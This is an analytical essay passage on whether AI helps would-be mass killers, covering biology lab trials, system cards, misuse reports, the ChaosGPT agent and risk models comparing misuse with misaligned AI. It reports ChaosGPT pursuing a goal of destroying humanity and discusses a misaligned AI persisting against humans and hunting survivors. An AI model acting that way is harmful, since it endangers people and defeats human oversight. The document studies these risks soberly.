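In a written test, an expert has already worked out what to ask. A beginner with a dish of dying cells may not know what to ask or which details matter, and may not recognize a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues found that volunteers who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and that 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because it's easier to copy a technique after watching someone do it. Laboratory work also involves many steps, and one early mistake can ruin weeks of work.

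These findings seem to support the view that tacit knowledge is the main barrier. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND of the volunteers' conversations and notebooks, found a second explanation: the models often gave bad advice.

In the DNA assembly task, volunteers first had to make some choices that required no manual skill. The notebooks showed that only 29 people in the AI group had used a combination that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded, a rate of 41 percent. The original count had credited 56 people with the right choices, which implied a success rate of 21 percent and made the bench work look like the problem.

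The practical barrier remains, since 17 of the 29 with a workable plan still failed. The 29 may also have been more careful than the rest, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the others might have failed in the lab even with a workable plan. But while more accurate advice can't give someone manual skill, it can stop them from spending eight weeks on a plan that was never going to work. The reanalysis found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. A repeat of the trial could reasonably be expected to find a larger effect, though nobody can tell from the transcripts how much larger.

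### What the developers report about newer models

AI companies publish "system cards", which describe a new model's abilities and risks. OpenAI classifies a model as "High" for biology if it could meaningfully help novices with basic relevant training to create biological or chemical threats, according to the definition quoted by BGR, a technology news site. It gave its ChatGPT agent this classification in July 2025 as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the system could provide such help. A year later, OpenAI was treating all three of its GPT-5.6 models as High, including the fastest and cheapest.

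Anthropic has also become more worried. In June 2026, it judged that its Mythos 5 model might help people make known weapons but did not reach the company's threshold for new ones. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In August, Anthropic said that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious actor capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". In the September card for the next versions, Anthropic again judged that they fell short of the threshold for new weapons, but thought they could help people with basic training make known ones.

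These are companies' judgments of their own products, and a company may have reason to exaggerate a model's power or play down its danger. They also rest mostly on tests that involve no laboratory work, and in 2025 such tests overestimated what novices could do. That finding doesn't apply to "well-resourced" attackers, because people with training and equipment can put good advice to use. Most such attackers would be governments, which want to survive. Aum Shinrikyo is the worrying exception, though it had the resources without the competence.

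No known disease has come close to killing everyone, so someone trying to cause human extinction would probably need something new. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI asked two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get ideas for new threats from GPT-6.2 Astra, its November 2026 flagship, with the safeguards removed. They concluded that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". The experts used short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone with no specialist knowledge, so the result is reassuring about such people but less so about an expert who already has an idea and wants help with it.

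Automation could eventually matter more than tutoring, because someone who can hand the work to a machine doesn't need practical skill. OpenAI had an outside group measure how much of a simulated laboratory project Astra could do on its own, but hasn't decided what result would be worrying. Scientists in Shanghai have built a real laboratory in which AI agents turn ordinary written requests into experiments on DNA. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, notes that people still had to set up the laboratory, restock it and deal with some equipment failures, and that the scientists' paper doesn't show that a novice could do anything dangerous with it.

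### What people have actually used AI for

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) provides evidence from real users. It covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The clearest uplift was in hacking. Individual criminals and activists ran campaigns against many victims at once, which would have taken a team of skilled people a year earlier. Hacking takes place entirely on computers, so hackers barely face the practical barrier that stopped the volunteers in Cambridge.

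The biology section has five cases, all involving working scientists. One group sought funding to study changes that might help a mosquito-borne virus spread and evade immunity. Another researcher was planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. A third user spent about an hour having Claude draft a grant application about viruses related to smallpox. The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins, which can be used to develop painkillers as well as poisons.

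Anthropic had reasons for concern. The users were in countries where it doesn't offer its models and had hidden their locations. The first project was planned for a military institute, and the researcher in the fifth case told Claude to keep the descriptions of certain toxins vague in progress reports. But the company says it does "not assert that they intended harm", and the same research could lead to vaccines or drugs. The help was also often modest. In the bird flu case, Anthropic's filters confined the researcher to its weakest models, and the company considered those models' contribution mainly clerical.

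*The New York Times* called the cases "potential plots", which goes further than Anthropic did. None of the five shows any sign that someone wanted mass death. The three virus projects involve scientists on state grants, and the state wants the country to survive, so the danger is mostly that of a laboratory accident, or of a state weapons program that the scientists may not know about. In Torres's terms, the accident would be error and the weapons program would be terror by someone who isn't omnicidal.

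Anthropic chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't rule out that an omnicidal person has used these models. The company thinks its safeguards would probably stop anyone who openly announced a plan to cause harm, but a company can see what people ask for much more easily than why they want it. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that users don't declare like comic-book villains that they want to kill everybody. The Palm Springs bomber's questions to a chatbot about explosives may not have revealed his motive either.

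In April 2023 an anonymous user set up an AI agent called ChaosGPT and gave it a list of goals that began with destroying humanity. It was a version of Auto-GPT, an open-source program that let a language model break a goal into tasks and carry them out. The agent searched the web for the most powerful nuclear weapon, tried and failed to recruit another AI agent, and posted threats on Twitter, where it gained thousands of followers before the site suspended the account. Some people were alarmed, but many treated it as a joke, which it may well have been. Its failure is weak evidence about present systems, because agents in 2023 lost track of almost any long task, whereas Anthropic found that AI agents did nearly all of the work in one 2026 data theft. The episode is also weak evidence about motives, since typing the instruction took almost no effort.

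### What the trials leave out

*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far the tests are from an estimate of real-world risk. Even the laboratory trial is a long way from one. Its volunteers had an equipped laboratory and supplies, didn't have to hide their work, and did the tasks separately without ever having to combine them into one project. A real attacker would have a harder job in all these respects. On the other hand, the volunteers were paid by the hour and weren't allowed to study at home, while someone obsessed with ending the world could work at it for years. Nobody knows which set of differences matters more.

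Using a harmless virus kept the trial safe but also limited what it could show. A success shows only that someone can carry out certain laboratory procedures. No ethical experiment could test the rest of what an omnicidal actor would need, including a pathogen that would spread around the world and leave no survivors.

The trial also switched off the safeguards that the public faces. Most developers of leading models block dangerous requests in some way, so an ordinary user would probably get less help than the model could give. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong restrictions on biology, but organizations have to apply for access to Mythos. This protection depends on every capable model having safeguards, though. Anthropic reports that rival companies have secretly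 trained their own models on Claude's answers, and warns that the copies gain the abilities without the safeguards.

The biggest limitation is that a trial measures how much AI helps people on average, while the rare person Torres worries about might get far more out of an AI system than most. A group of 77 volunteers almost certainly includes no such person.

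## Calculations, expert forecasts and the comparison with misaligned AI

Trials can't settle the question, so anyone who wants a numerical estimate of the risk has to calculate it or ask forecasters. The calculations start from the idea that if enough people are able to cause a catastrophe, some of them will do so.

### Bostrom's apocalyptic residual

Bostrom developed this thought in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* in 2019. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (somewhat harmful), but the urn may also contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He hypothesized that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world gets far better at policing individuals and at global governance. He defined devastation as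 the death of at least 15 percent of people, or a drop in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. He left open whether the hypothesis is true.

His main example is "easy nukes". A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Suppose instead that physicists in the 1930s had discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Secrecy would only have delayed the spread of this knowledge, because other people would have made the same discovery, and no government could have confiscated all the glass. Some people would then have destroyed cities out of hatred, for revenge or extortion, because of delusions, or just to see what would happen.

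Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for actors who would destroy civilization even if doing so would badly harm themselves. He thinks it plausible that this group includes more than one person in a million, or at least 8,000 people today. Torres guessed a few hundred, but the two figures count different people. Bostrom's includes people who don't want humanity dead, because in his "easy nukes" scenario, where individuals can easily make nuclear weapons, civilization falls when hundreds of people each destroy a city.

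The easier a weapon is to make, the less destructive it has to be to threaten civilization. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could make a disease in that time that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably last only a few years. He cites Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda as groups that sought such weapons and would likely have used them. These examples are convincing for the bomb but less so for the disease, because al-Qaeda wanted a world to rule over and Aum expected its own members to survive. However, a group could misjudge its chances of surviving, as Aum probably did.

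Nobody knows whether a black ball exists. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calls such technologies "recipes for ruin" and contrasts Bostrom's view with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that they are extremely unlikely to turn up. He thinks this disagreement underlies many disputes about both AI and biology. It also limits what we can learn from counting dangerous people, because in a friendly enough world even a large number of them could not end civilization.

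Bostrom estimated that halving the residual would reduce this type of risk by only 5 or 10 percent. It would take many attackers to devastate civilization with a technology that lets an ordinary person kill a million people, but only one with a technology that kills everybody. Halving the residual helps only if the number of attackers needed falls between half the residual and all of it, which is a narrow range because that number could vary by several orders of magnitude.

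Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, replied that Bostrom had paid too little attention to who these people are and how they become dangerous. The membership of the residual can change, and Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism creates a significant fraction of it. Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. If Ćirković is right, the intensive surveillance that Bostrom considers as a remedy could radicalize more people and make the problem worse. Deradicalization might at least give humanity more time.

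The general point is sound, since people do acquire such views and sometimes lose them. But the evidence that totalitarianism causes them is weak, because the main example is fictional. Aum's members, the Columbine shooters and the Palm Springs bomber all grew up in democracies.

### Sotos's model

The physician John Sotos expressed the same idea as an equation in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2018). He suggested that astronomers see no sign of alien civilizations because most destroy themselves once many individuals control advanced biotechnology.

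His model has two inputs, the number of actors who could end civilization (E) and the chance that a given actor does so in any one year (P). If the actors are independent, the chance that none of them ends civilization within y years is (1−P)^(Ey). Setting this equal to one half and solving for y gives the median survival time, which is about 0.7/(EP) when P is small.

Sotos used scientific publishing as a guide to E, the number of people able to end civilization. Over eight years, more than 1.5 million different names appeared on papers indexed under genetic techniques, and almost 180,000 of them appeared on five or more. He thought that a few new inventions could quickly give 10,000 people the ability to end civilization. If each has a one-in-ten-million chance of doing so in a given year, the yearly risk is 0.1 percent. The cumulative risk reaches 1 percent in about 10 years, and civilization's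 median survival time is about 700 years.

Sotos assumed that every attempt succeeds, which the history of attempts contradicts. If only one attempt in 100 works, the yearly risk falls to 0.001 percent and median survival rises to about 70,000 years. He also worked out what happens if the number of capable actors grows, and the last column of this table applies his formula with 2 percent annual growth.

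| Actors | Yearly chance of an attempt, per actor | Attempts that succeed | Time to a 1% total risk | Median survival | Median if actors grow 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | all | 10 years | 700 years | 135 years |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 | 1,000 years | 70,000 years | 360 years |
| 180,000 | 1 in 10 million | all | 7 months | 39 years | 29 years |
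| 1 million | 1 in 1 billion | all | 10 years | 700 years | 135 years |

If the number of actors is fixed, making success 100 times less likely makes civilization last 100 times longer, but if the number grows steadily, civilization lasts less than three times longer. So the attackers' incompetence protects civilization in the long run only if the number of capable people stops growing. That number can't grow forever, though, and Sotos warns that the formula becomes meaningless over long periods.

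Sotos had counts to guide his choice of E but nothing comparable for P. Torres's guess gives a rough check on P. Suppose that 300 of the world's eight billion people are omnicidal and that each makes one attempt during 40 years of adult life. The chance that a randomly chosen person makes an attempt in a given year is then about one in a billion, a hundredth of Sotos's figure. With 10,000 capable actors who are no more likely to be omnicidal than anyone else, median survival is again about 70,000 years, even if every attempt succeeds. If only one in 100 succeeds, it is about 7 million years.

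That comparison covers only deliberate attacks, while Sotos's P includes any reason someone might set off the catastrophe, including ineptitude and bad design. If an actor's yearly chance of causing a fatal accident is one in ten million and the chance of a deliberate attack is one in a billion, accidents make up 99 percent of the risk. One could then accept Sotos's most alarming results and still think that omnicidal people add little to the risk.

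Real actors aren't independent either. A spectacular attack might inspire imitators, while a failed one would probably lead governments to restrict access. Sotos leaves out near misses, though societies usually learn from them. Defense enters the model only by reducing E, so a vaccine either removes an actor's ability to end civilization or does nothing, whereas a real vaccine might arrive late and save half the population. Sotos has good reasons to doubt that defense will keep up, since each new threat might need its own remedy and billions of people might need doses before the disease reached them.

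People with the necessary skill may also be less likely to have the motive, since years of training and supervision probably filter out some unstable people. But a determined person could still get through, and Sotos acknowledges that if even one capable actor is certain to act, everyone else's restraint makes no difference.

Nobody knows P, and using a single average for it makes the outlook seem worse than it is. Suppose P is equally likely to be either zero or two in ten million, which averages to Sotos's figure. The chance of surviving 700 years is then about 62 percent instead of 50 percent, because in half the cases there is no danger.

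In this model, a civilization ends when it can no longer communicate across interstellar space. That doesn't require extinction, and Sotos notes that wrecking critical infrastructure might be enough. An earlier model by the mathematician Joshua Cooper, which Sotos summarizes, comes closer to extinction. Cooper gave each of 10 billion people a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing a disease that would kill about half the population, with some variation, and let the population grow by 2 percent a year. On average, the population took 8,000 years to fall below 4,000.

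Cooper's inputs imply about 1,000 releases in the first year, so civilization would collapse almost immediately, even though the 8,000 years sounds much more comforting than Sotos's 700. The number of attackers would shrink with the population, so a small remnant could survive for a long time.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasters can consider factors that an equation leaves out, but most surveys cover events far smaller than extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Both groups estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028.

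The median expert forecast was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants didn't expect that before 2030, but the institute found that OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025. The experts also thought safeguards would greatly reduce the risk. If AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus, the median forecast was 1.25 percent, but it fell to 0.4 percent if companies also secured their models and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

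When Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters for the 2026 study of the laboratory trial, after o3 had passed the test, the median risk for 2028 was again 0.3 percent, not 1.5 percent. The new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The participants were different, so this doesn't show that experts changed their minds, but it suggests that the earlier ones had read too much into a written test.

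Sixty-five people answered again after learning that AI had not clearly helped novices in the laboratory. Of these, 26 lowered their forecasts, nine raised them and 30 did not change them. The median fell to 0.2 percent. When they were asked to suppose that a repeat of the trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, their median forecast was 0.7 percent.

The forecasters behind these medians disagreed widely. In the first round, a quarter of them gave 0.005 percent or less and another quarter gave 1 percent or more, at least a 200-fold difference. The question also covered laboratory leaks, so even a confident answer would not show how much of the risk comes from people who want to cause an epidemic.

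*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the risk from lone attackers separately. It estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent if AI enabled another tenth of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped them plan an attack. The increase amounts to 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, or fewer than one person in 5,000 worldwide.

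Forecasts for larger disasters are lower. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 4 percent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity by 2100. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts their answers into a yearly risk of about 0.05 percent. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the tournament's superforecasters and experts both thought biology less likely than AI or nuclear war to cause a catastrophe or extinction. They made their forecasts before ChatGPT came out, so they may have underestimated how much AI could add to biological risk.

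More recently, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. The experts' estimate was much more alarming. They gave a 21 percent chance that people's use of AI for weapons, cyberattacks or other mass harm would have catastrophic results by 2030. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described this as mass harm "that could kill millions", but a loss of more than $100 billion also counted as catastrophic, and a cyberattack could cause that without killing anyone. The experts also gave every one of the 24 risks in the survey, including exposure to toxic content, more than a 5 percent chance of catastrophe even with practical precautions. Their numbers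 are probably more useful for ranking the risks than for measuring them.

### Ord's estimate and Thorstad's criticism

The best-known estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe itself are Toby Ord's. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, he estimated a one-in-six chance in the next century, including about one in ten from misaligned AI and one in 30 from engineered pandemics. Omnicidal people account for only part of the pandemic figure, since states and accidents could also cause such a pandemic.

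*Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (Thorstad, 2023) opens with Ord's remark that as biotechnology spreads, the pool of people who might include someone with "omnicidal tendencies" grows thousands or millions of times larger. Thorstad, a philosopher, objects that Ord never shows how such considerations lead to his risk estimate of one in 30. He adds that most experts doubt biotechnology will let people engineer radically new or catastrophic pathogens, and that disease has rarely driven mammals extinct.

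Commenters answered that Thorstad's evidence about expert opinion came from only a few groups, and that amateur biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than it is now. Those replies are reasonable, but they don't supply the missing steps. Even if the pool grows a million times larger, it may still be unlikely to contain anyone who is both omnicidal and competent if it began small enough. Ord's figure is also high compared with the superforecasters'. They gave 4 percent for an engineered pathogen that kills over 1 percent of people, and Ord gave about 3.3 percent for one that permanently ends or ruins humanity's prospects. Anyone who accepts both figures has to think that most engineered pandemics that kill over 1 percent of people would be existential catastrophes.

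### Why many writers put misaligned AI first

Ord's ranking is common among people who write about existential risk from AI, and the main argument for it is that a misaligned AI could be more persistent than an omnicidal person. Such a person usually works alone, makes mistakes and dies or goes to prison after one attempt. A misaligned system more capable than any human could learn from its failures and try again. It could also deliberately go after survivors, which a virus cannot do. It would not need a rare hatred of humanity either, because, as Torres noted, indifference would be enough.

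Sotos allows machines to count toward E, but his assumption of independence fits them even less well than it fits people. Ten thousand copies of one AI model would probably share any flaw. Most of the risk then depends on whether training has given that model a dangerous goal, and good luck or unusually good behavior in a few copies would not reduce it much.

The main argument for ranking misuse at least as high as misalignment is that misuse requires less. Misalignment becomes an existential threat only if AI systems acquire dangerous goals and can defeat everyone who tries to stop them, and researchers dispute how likely that is. Some people already want humanity dead, and an AI system could be dangerous in their hands long before it could overpower the world by itself. Solving alignment in the narrow sense of making AI do what its user wants would not remove this threat, because the AI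 would also obey a user who wanted to kill everyone.

In remarks quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that there may be many people who would kill millions if it were easy, and that "sooner or later one of them will do it". According to Transformer, such warnings rest on limited evidence. Amodei's argument is essentially Bostrom's and has the same gap, because "sooner or later" could mean ten years or ten thousand, depending on numbers that nobody has.

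Recent surveys give some support to the view that misuse is a greater risk than misalignment. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, weapons and cyberattacks were among the five most severe risks, while AI systems pursuing unintended goals were not. Experts gave the highest chance of catastrophe, 21.5 percent, to dangerous capabilities, but that category covers misuse, misalignment and accidents, so it may include some of their worry about misalignment. The forecast also covered only five years and set the threshold for catastrophe at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which favors the threat that could arrive first.

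The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 that used a much higher threshold, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity. The median expert gave this a 2 percent chance by 2100 if AI progress is slow until 2030, and 10 percent if by then AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The institute didn't divide these figures between misuse and misalignment. When it asked about the causes of much smaller events, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, forecasters named deliberate weaponization less often than infrastructure errors, cyberattacks and military systems.

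The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports a median forecast of 12.3 percent by 2100 from four leading AI models in September, compared with 5 percent from the human experts when they assumed no particular speed of progress. One model had matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark in July, but success on questions that resolve within months is limited evidence of skill at forecasting a catastrophe that has never happened.

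Even a high ranking for misuse would be little evidence about the risk from omnicidal people, because misuse also covers criminals who want money and governments that want power, most of which need other people alive. The case for ranking misalignment first therefore seems stronger for outright extinction, provided that AI systems become capable enough to threaten everyone.

If they do, however, the two dangers may merge. Someone who gave ChaosGPT's goal to a much stronger system with no safeguards would not need to find recruits, learn biology or survive a failed first attempt. The main reasons for thinking that omnicidal people will fail concern the limits of people who act alone, and this person would have the system's help.
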